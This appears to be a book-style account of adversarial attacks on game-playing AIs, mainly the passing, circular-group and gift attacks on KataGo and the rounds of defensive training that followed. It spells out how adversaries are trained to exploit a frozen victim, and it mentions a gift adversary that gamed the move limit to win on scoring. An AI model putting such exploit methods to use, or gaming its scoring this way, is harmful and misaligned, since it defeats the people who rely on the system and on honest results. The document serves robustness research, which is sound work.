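Lauffer and colleagues tried this on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary. In training, it had learned a routine in which both cooks circle the kitchen clockwise. The adversary went anticlockwise, which works just as well, and the two cooks got stuck because neither moved aside.

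The weaknesses an adversary finds depend on its goal. In a coin-collecting game where players can't see each other, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 with an adversary that tried to minimise its score. With a second adversary, which looked for behaviour that another player could cooperate with but the victim could not, the victim's score fell to 0.16. A victim trained with a rational version of this second attack scored slightly lower in training, at 0.93, but scored at least 0.84 with both adversaries.

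### Many failures in simulated football

One trained adversary usually finds one weakness. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method designed to find many. It searches for starting positions from which TiZero, a system that learned eleven-a-side football in a simulator over 45 days, plays badly.

MADRID begins with random placements of the ball and the 20 outfield players, then shifts them slightly and plays on for up to 128 timesteps (a full match has 3,000). It scores each position by its estimated *regret*:

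regret = (a stand-in's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself),

where a goal for counts as 1, a goal against as −1 and no goal as 0. The 51 stand-ins were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple built-in bots. For each stand-in, MADRID keeps the worst position found for TiZero in each of 160 areas of the pitch, and uses the positions it has kept as starting points for further search. In his thesis, Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applies evolutionary search of this kind to prompts that make language models misbehave.

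TiZero did slightly better than the stand-ins from random positions, but in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker stand-in did better. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes scored own goals without pressure.

These figures probably overstate how bad the positions are, since each score averages only four short games and MADRID keeps the highest scores, including the lucky ones. The search also sets every player's position directly, so it finds positions where errors do a lot of damage but doesn't show that an opponent could create them in a match. One of the weaknesses needs little setup, however. TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend by getting in the way instead of tackling, so an opponent who slowed down could walk the ball past three defenders and score.

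## The circular-group attack on Go programs

The robots that lost to fallen opponents were not especially good at their games, so stronger programs might not have had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their adversaries beat it in nearly every game, though they otherwise played like beginners, and one of their two tricks was simple enough for a person to learn. The experiments, from 2022 and 2023, tested the networks of that time, not the version of KataGo that Shin Jin-seo played in 2026.

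### Groups, liberties and life

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of a Go board form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. Players score by occupying points and surrounding empty ones.

A group is *alive* if the opponent can never capture it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. An opposing stone in either eye would have no liberties as long as the other eye was open, so the opponent can't fill them both. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is *dead*, even while it is still on the board. Good players usually leave dead groups alone, because capturing them takes moves that could be played elsewhere.

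A group can form a closed loop around enemy stones. The loop gives it no special protection. If the enemy surrounds the group from outside, the group dies unless it makes two eyes, breaks out or captures some of the stones around it.

### How KataGo picks a move

Like AlphaGo, KataGo estimates how likely each move is and the chance of winning from a position. One neural network produces both estimates, the first from its *policy head* and the second from its *value head*. When it chose moves using the policy head alone, without search, KataGo was about as good as a top-100 European player.

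The search examines positions one at a time, and each one counts as a visit. It starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. At each of KataGo's turns along the way, it follows the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average value estimate of the positions examined after c, and P(c) is the probability the policy head gives c. N is the number of positions examined so far from this point in the tree, n(c) is the number of those after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates as likely but the search has barely tried. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When it has used up its visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has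 examined most.

During self-play, the policy head learns to predict the moves the search selects, and the value head learns to predict who wins. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples for the network.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needed only about 128 visits a move to match the best human players. With 512 visits, its rating would have been more than 600 points above the top player's. These estimates are rough because they compare KataGo with human players through a chain of results between other programs.

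### Training against a frozen KataGo

The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can also run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, but it can't see the network's weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access. Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with one from the same period that made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. They point out that an attacker who could force moves on an opponent could simply make it resign.

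The attack trains an adversary with a modified version of KataGo's own training method. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from its own turns so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also uses a different search, which draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy head. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it rejects traps that a good player would avoid. Suppose a move wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers correctly. Ordinary search would value the move at close to zero, but the adversarial search would value it at about 95% if KataGo's policy head gives the correct answer a probability of only 5%.

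This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. They used the first model for training and most of the matches.

The last change is a *curriculum*, a series of gradually stronger victims. The adversary starts with random weights and would lose every game to a fully trained KataGo, so it plays early versions first and moves on when it wins more than half its games. It can learn even from games it loses, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details like who will own each point at the end.

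### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 (a GPU used to train neural networks), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary secured one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, but left a few stones in KataGo's area. When the adversary then passed, KataGo passed too and lost when the board was scored.

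The cause was the scoring rules, a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules remove stray stones only if the group around them would survive even if its owner never moved again. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary's stray stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

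Wang and colleagues studied 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%, so a network of this general type can evaluate such positions accurately if it has trained on them.

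Some people objected that KataGo was only behaving as a sensible human player would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on any others. The error was real under the rules KataGo was using, but it had little to do with fighting or territory. A little search was also enough to prevent it, with the adversary's win rate falling to 15% when KataGo used eight visits a move and to almost nothing at 32.

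The researchers fixed the problem with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has legal moves outside its own provably safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a new match. The rule had small drawbacks. In play without search, the patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. It also kept playing long after a game was decided, which frustrates human opponents.

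The patch also created a new weakness. In a stand-off called a *seki*, whichever player moves first loses stones, so neither should play there. The patched program sometimes couldn't pass and had to make the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up these stand-offs, but it lost to the unpatched version of KataGo.

### The circular group

The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched KataGo. This time they trained the adversary against 11 versions without search, starting with a very small early network. They then trained it against the final version with search, raising the search in steps from two visits to 131,072. The resulting adversary led KataGo to build a large group in a closed loop, then surrounded and captured it.

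| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout. Its success against the unpatched program shows that it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. The last two rows are less certain than the others. With 50 games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 83%. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads in the last match to finish in reasonable time, and more threads tend to weaken its play at the same number of visits.

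Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version had used 7.6% and already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went to KataGo's search in the later stages of training. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo.

Playing strangely did not work well against the patched KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple attacks by hand, including random moves around the edge of the board and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image. At most, mirror play beat the patched version very occasionally. But edge play won 45% of games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search, and a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to random moves.

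### One game

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move.

The adversary opened with weak, unusual moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human player in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Its other stones stayed near the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this helped the adversary later, because KataGo tended not to answer moves in areas where it was already strong.

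From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's group in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, the group formed a loop and was cut off from KataGo's other stones. KataGo could still have saved it with one simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found, and it would then have won by a huge margin. Instead it played elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 closed the trap. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover.

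In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture, often until the move before it. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more gradually.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so few of its games are close. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of game records from FAR AI, where several of the team worked, includes 20 of the adversary's wins, 18 of them by more than 100 points. The adversary's four losses in the collection are by 127.5 to 282.5 points.

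Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, the adversary had built a loop or was one stone short of completing it. In four games it could have captured the loop but let KataGo save it, in some cases because the adversary's search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out or connected to safety, usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

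### More search

KataGo lost fewer games when it searched more, but this may be because it built fewer loops, not because it evaluated them better. In the loss formula, search could lower r(s), the frequency of the dangerous positions, without lowering c(s), the harm done by KataGo's errors in them. Wang and colleagues compare this to someone who rarely eats a poisonous mushroom because they dislike all mushrooms, whether or not they can recognise the poisonous ones.

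To separate the two effects, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When KataGo searched these positions again, it preferred a winning move in five at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000, so more search improved its choice of moves.

The adversary could respond with deeper traps. In 25 games that an earlier version won against KataGo with much less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. This resembles the horizon effect in chess engines. Until a search reaches the capture, it relies on value estimates that rate the loop as safe.

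The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search each position for a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five. More search was not a practical defence, because even ten million visits took over an hour per move on good home hardware.

More search didn't help the adversary either. It did best at 128 to 600 visits, and its results may have worsened slightly beyond that.

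The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's habits. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was winning by surrounding large groups and leaving many single stones for KataGo to capture. This worked against strong versions of KataGo without search, but less and less well against a much weaker early version. The weak version often captured stones or defended when it didn't need to, as beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the group.

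### Beginners beat the adversary

Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the circular-group adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he also beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team then let the public play the circular-group adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games there in a month and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu.

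KataGo beats top professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues use this loop as evidence that they found a weakness in KataGo rather than just training a better Go program with little compute. The games against amateurs were a flawed test because the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo. But its attacks transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo, so the researchers doubt that a correct model would have made much difference.

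In the spinning-top picture of games, such loops become rarer as players get stronger, so results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly free of them, as Wang and colleagues point out. This loop may have gone unnoticed because its weakest member plays in a way no sensible opponent would. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them.

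### Other programs and human players

The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs without training against them, winning 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

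People adapted the attack much more successfully. Pelrine, whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He first placed a small group where KataGo would surround it. In one game he reached a position where KataGo's best move completed the loop around this group. He then surrounded the loop from outside and made the capture certain before KataGo defended. Meanwhile, he secured enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

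Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. FAR AI's records also show that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available there at the time. He captured the loop even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

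He also beat the same bot after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

Other players later used circular groups to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Pelrine's results suggest that an attacker doesn't need access to the target program. The attacker may only need to find a weakness in an open program, learn the idea behind it, and try it on a closed one.

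### A similar attack on AlphaZero

The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built for poker also played Go. Their victim was a private copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. As in Wang's attack, the exploiter's search used the victim's policy to predict the victim's replies, and the victim searched more as training went on. The two teams worked at about the same time.

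Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. This AlphaZero's strength is uncertain because it had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against other programs and, depending on the comparison, placed it between a top-300 human player and slightly better than the best human. KataGo at 4,096 visits was well above that range, so Wang's results are stronger evidence that superhuman programs can have such weaknesses. The AlphaZero result shows that an adversary could also learn to beat another program of the same kind.

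### Why loops cause trouble

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed that its network counts liberties in a way that works for most groups but fails on loops. The network is *convolutional*, which means each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a large group therefore has to travel along its stones from layer to layer.

A simplified rule shows how this could go wrong. Credit each liberty to one stone, and let l(i) be the number credited to stone i. In each layer, stone i passes this total to its neighbour j:

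m(i→j) = l(i) + the totals that i has received from its other neighbours.

If the group has no loop, there is only one route between any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once and the final count is right. In a loop, the totals keep circulating and add the same liberties again, because nothing in them marks which liberties they already include. In a ring of 20 stones with four liberties, a stone with no liberties of its own would receive four from each direction after 20 steps, for a total of eight, and the total would reach 16 after 40 steps. A group with four liberties would then look very safe, which fits KataGo's confidence just before its loops are captured.

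Wang and colleagues tested the role of the loop by making very small changes to positions. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone to break the loop. The score changed by at most one point, and the best moves and every group's liberties stayed the same. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

They then compared the network's activations on such pairs of positions. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of activations with one number for each point) changed across the whole board when the loop broke. The same channels differed between the KataGo they had attacked and a later version trained on loops. When they compared two positions in which the loop was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

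This is good evidence that the loop itself causes the misjudgement, but much weaker evidence for double counting. The researchers warn that an error starting earlier in the network may affect the channels in layer 26. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine as input, so the network doesn't have to work out every count itself. Wu's account would need to explain why that information doesn't correct the mistake.

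A shortage of training examples would help explain why KataGo never learned a better rule. Large loops are very uncommon in normal play, so a rule that fails on them loses very few self-play games. The adversary's network was also convolutional and much smaller than KataGo's, yet it learned enough about loops to win with them, which suggests that convolution doesn't make the problem impossible to learn. KataGo resisted this adversary much better after training on some of the adversary's positions, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) beat later versions with new circular attacks.

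Self-play may be the reason the examples stayed so rare. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, which would leave nothing to exploit, but KataGo played against opponents that shared its misjudgement. A player that evaluates loops as safe has no reason to try to capture one, so these games were unlikely to expose the error. The passing trick fits this account too, as do some older weaknesses. Go programs have often misread some complicated openings and *ladders*, long chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo's developers had dealt with these by hand, adding a routine that reads ladders and a collection of opening variations for training.

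The same attack also beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which other people had trained, so an accident in KataGo's training is an unlikely explanation. But like KataGo, both programs combined convolutional networks with self-play, so we can't tell from their losses which of the two contributes more to the weakness.

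## Attempts to make Go programs robust

If KataGo misjudged loops because they rarely came up in self-play, training it on more of them should help. David Wu began doing this in December 2022. Researchers then attacked three of the KataGo networks released over the next year and a half, and each still had an exploitable weakness.

### Training KataGo on loops

Self-play games normally begin on an empty board. In *positional adversarial training*, some begin from chosen positions instead, and KataGo plays both sides. If the position contains a loop of stones in danger of capture, one side has to rescue it and the other to capture it, so the network gets examples of both and learns which side actually wins. Wu wrote the first positions by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from these positions, and the share grew to a few tenths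 of a percent as online players found other kinds of loop.

This worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against the 2022 network playing without search. The May 2023 network, also playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the same adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page of game records from FAR AI.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, and seven of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000. Seven wins in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The attack had barely changed, except that the loop now tended to be at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

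In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training on these positions as the May 2023 network. The table gives the whole sequence. The adversaries always used 600 visits.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's wins | Attack's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
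| June 2022 | Original circular attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| May 2023 | Original attack, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New circular attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New circular attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large-loop attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
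| May 2024 | Large-loop attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The first row has 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14%, because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of training KataGo higher.)

The last column gives the total compute used to train each adversary, including the training of the earlier adversary it started from. Someone who already has the earlier adversary needs much less compute. The large-loop attack took 293 GPU-days beyond that earlier training, under 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

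At 4,096 visits, the success rate of the circular attacks rose from 47% to 65% to 75%. This doesn't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat, because each adversary trained on a different schedule and for a different length of time, and the researchers stopped the last one while it was still improving. None of the three reached the original 97%. Tseng and colleagues think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the loop in every game, which may mean that little else worked.

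Pelrine, who had learned the original attack, also found this one hard to copy. He failed more than 20 times against the December network at 512 visits before he won. FAR AI's commentary on the games, *Positional adversarial training*, explains how he did it. He first threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones. KataGo let him take the tail, apparently because connecting it would have lost the whole loop. Capturing the tail was also Pelrine's last threat against the loop, but it gained so much that any player might have done it for that gain alone. KataGo still had one chance to save the loop, but it played elsewhere and lost the loop.

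In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the circular attack's success rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained the large-loop adversary. Pelrine beat the December network with this method at 4,096 visits on his third try, so it was easier for a person to carry out than the attack it replaced.

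### The gift attack

The gift attack involves no loop. The researchers started its adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned about loops, to encourage it to find something different.

The attack relies on *superko*, a rule against repeating an earlier board position, which stops players from capturing and recapturing forever. Suppose White has a single stone inside a dead black group. White adds a second stone beside it, and Black captures both by playing one stone. Superko forbids White from capturing that stone in return, because White would again have one stone there and Black none, as before White added the second stone. White has to play elsewhere, and Black uses the extra move to make a second eye, which saves the group. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's account for general readers, has a diagram of such a position.

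White can recapture legally by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, because the recapture then no longer repeats a position. The adversary therefore needs solid groups that offer few such threats.

In one game in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm, and kept making such gifts. At move 344, a gift revived a black group at the top of the board. Another gift revived a black group on the left at move 366, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

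This mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift wouldn't have gained anything even without the rule.

Wu's best guess was that KataGo's network falls for the gift attack because it learned from many harmless cases that the shape involved is safe. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and superko doesn't matter. When Wu changed the superko rule in the adversary's positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. If he is right, the attack is a very clean example of exploiting a learned shortcut. One reader had suggested that it might instead be another horizon problem, with the disaster too many moves away for KataGo's search to reach. Wu replied on a forum that the disaster comes only two or three moves after the gift and that the network's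 policy head and value head both misjudge it, which is why a bit more search usually fixes the error. The attack's success rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits.

The gift adversary never beat the 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But the older networks that Wu checked misjudged the same positions. The error c(s) in the loss formula was probably there all along, and the adversary had learned to raise r(s) only against the network it trained on.

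Pelrine won with a gift once, when KataGo used one visit, and failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could easily set up the shapes, but KataGo didn't make the gift. He and his colleagues suspect that KataGo has to search enough of the board to find no better move, but not search enough around the gift to find the capture. Apparently the adversary can strike this balance when a person can't.

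### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could only add positions that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried playing both roles themselves, in the hope that the attacks would eventually run out. They started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original circular adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. The victim trains against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its results stop improving.
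2. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of the new victim, which begins with little search and gets more as the adversary starts to win.

In the first step, the victim played the adversary in 18% of its games and itself in the rest. The researchers chose this mixture after trial runs. With too little self-play the victim lost much of its ordinary strength, and with too much it learned the defence slowly.

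The defences worked against the attacks they were designed to stop. With 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against its training adversary. But it rarely reached 100%, even against an opponent that played terribly by normal standards.

Each victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent games, and the victim's window was large enough to hold the games from every previous round, so it kept training on games against the old attacks. The researchers hadn't planned this. The adversaries' windows were smaller and lost the previous round's games each time, but new adversaries could generally still beat old victims. Both sides were therefore improving against past opponents as well as current ones, rather than cycling through strategies as a program can in rock-paper-scissors.

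For the final test, the researchers ran the second step once more, for longer than usual, to train an adversary that the last victim had not faced. This ninth adversary won 59% of games against that victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. It also beat all the earlier victims at 4,096 visits, including three that had held off their own adversaries quite well. Those three adversaries had probably got stuck in training, and their victims were no sounder than the last one.

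Every adversary in the series attacked a loop, and they differed mostly in the group inside it. The second adversary made that group very large. The fourth, fifth and sixth took some territory of their own, then let the victim invade and cut off a small piece of it, which completed the loop. The ninth settled on a diamond of four stones. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, because the defense is nearly always to capture the inside group before losing the loop.

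Wu attributes the victim's failure to learn this to the enormous variety of fights involving loops. The loop can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and it may have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The liberties of nearby groups also vary, and some loops contain a second loop. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Too little of what the network learns from them carries over to loops, so it has many separate gaps, and an adversary settles on the first one or two it finds. Wu therefore thinks the kind of loop a particular adversary uses means little.

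Results across the two projects fit this explanation. The ninth adversary had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network but won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits, so Wu's hand-written positions had not removed that weakness. The circular adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the nine-round victim. This result favours the nine-round method, which had covered a wider range of loops.

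### Fresh attacks on the final victim

The ninth adversary had trained against every version of the victim, an advantage an outsider would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the finished program.

The first started from the same early version as the gift adversary. Its training took 5% as much compute as the victim's, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had again learned to attack loops, but it now led the victim to build part of the loop from *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between the pairs. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary surrounded the loop and then threatened the joints one after another. Each time the victim connected,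 it used up one of the loop's last liberties, and the adversary captured the whole loop at move 223. Throughout this sequence, the victim could have captured any of several adversary stones.

The second adversary started from the original circular one and won about 91% of games at 512 visits. It began each game by passing several times, and the researchers could only guess why. When the adversary played Black, the victim could have won at once by passing too, since White gets points for moving second, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents that.

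More search largely stopped both attacks. At 4,096 visits they won 4% and 5% of games, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended network. So the nine rounds of training helped, and no attacker that played only against the finished program has beaten it regularly at high visits. It is hard to be confident that none could. Both adversaries had stopped improving when their training ended, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked at high visits.

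The adversaries used slightly more visits than the victim in the 512-visit matches, but this explains little of their success. Without any search, these two and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of games, and at 64 visits they won between 55% and 91%.

### Three measures of robustness

Whether the final victim is robust depends on what the word means. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions.

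The first is *human robustness*. A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over any of its decisions, would never consistently and deliberately get a much better result. An observer who knows how the game will turn out chooses which decisions to hand over, but gives the person no hints. The word "deliberately" excludes cases where beginners save a loop by making needless captures, which they sometimes do until they improve. None of the defended programs comes close to meeting this definition, because an amateur could step in and stop any of these attacks virtually every time.

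*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more compute per move than the victim. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require trying every possible way to train an adversary, but each successful attack gives an upper limit. For example, an adversary that wins 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits can be trained with at most 5% of the compute used to train the victim. For an adversary that wins half its games, the limit can never be above 100%, because a second copy of the victim would win half its games against the first.

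The third definition, *inference-compute robustness*, is about how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. The baseline was each program's play against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Against the strongest adversaries, every defended program needed more search to win than it needed against its own copy, so none met the definition. The defended programs did fairly well against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks.

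### What defence costs

The nine defence steps took 282 GPU-days altogether and the nine attack steps took 5,114, or 18 times as much. No victim trained against the ninth adversary, but even without it the ratio is about 15. The fourth round was the most lopsided, with eight GPU-days for the defence and 1,195 for the attack. (The researchers think they wasted about 420 of those days on an unsuitable training schedule.)

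Learning to resist a known attack therefore takes little compute, which helps a defender who is given the attacks. Wu was partly in this position, since he could use loops found by online players and by FAR AI. A defender who has to find the attacks alone needs compute for both sides, and most of the compute used on the final victim after 2022 went to its opponents. The defender also has to close every gap without knowing how many there are, because an attacker needs only one.

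Finding attacks is also difficult. During training, the gift adversary learned to prolong games with long exchanges of captures until they reached the move limit, where the position might count as a win that it couldn't have kept if play had continued. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. It stopped only after the researchers scored such games as losses, and later as worse than losses.

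Defence also reduces playing strength somewhat. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games, a gap of about 107 rating points. That gap matters little when both programs are more than 1,000 points above the best human rating on record. But KataGo's users mostly want it to be strong, and Tseng and colleagues say they were more willing than Wu to give up strength for robustness.

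"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" recommends developing ways to find attacks with less compute, which would help the defender most. It also suggests training against a population of opponents, using methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, and letting the victim keep learning while an opponent tries to exploit it.

### A network without convolution

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolution and self-play, so either could have caused their losses. To separate the two, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with self-play but without convolution.

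Wu hypothesizes that the problem arises because a convolutional network passes information around a loop layer by layer. A *transformer*, the design behind most language models, can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer. The researchers replaced the main body of KataGo's network with a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch, using only its own games. Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by people and convolutional programs, and could have picked up their mistakes.

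The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of compute per move. The researchers estimated that with 65,536 visits it still rated slightly above the best human. They also paid two professionals to play it. It beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li, according to FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*. The loss came from one of the complicated openings that KataGo's developers had dealt with by hand. The transformer hadn't trained on their positions.

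The original circular adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had never played one before. After more training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a loop, his easiest win over the defended programs. The attack took substantial compute this time, with 409 GPU-days of additional training compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

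This rules out the hypothesis that removing convolution would remove the weakness. The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network trained in a similar way as a control, so it wasn't exploiting something specific to transformers.

The transformer also misjudged a loop on an 11-by-11 board, where there is far less to follow than on a full-sized board, so its failures may not be due only to having too few layers (it has 16). Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%. More search corrected its judgment of the original position, with White's chance falling to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

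The network's design may matter a little. For a given playing strength, the transformer was somewhat less vulnerable to the original adversary than the control network. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the circular attack succeeded far less often against a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers than against the ordinary design, where its average success rate was 70.44%. According to Tseng and colleagues, that test used positions from the original attack. It is therefore weak evidence of how the network would do against an adversary trained against it. All the defences in this section looked good until someone trained an adversary against them.

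Self-play is now the main suspected cause of the vulnerability. The transformer experiment doesn't prove this, because it changed the network but kept self-play. The cause could also be deep learning more generally. In both the transformer and the control network, the vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the networks got stronger.

### Networks since 2024

A larger and stronger KataGo design came out in the same month as the May 2024 network, but the researchers didn't test it because their software would have needed a good deal of work first. KataGo's training has continued since then, and no one appears to have published an attack on any of its networks from 2025 or 2026, so how robust they are is unknown.

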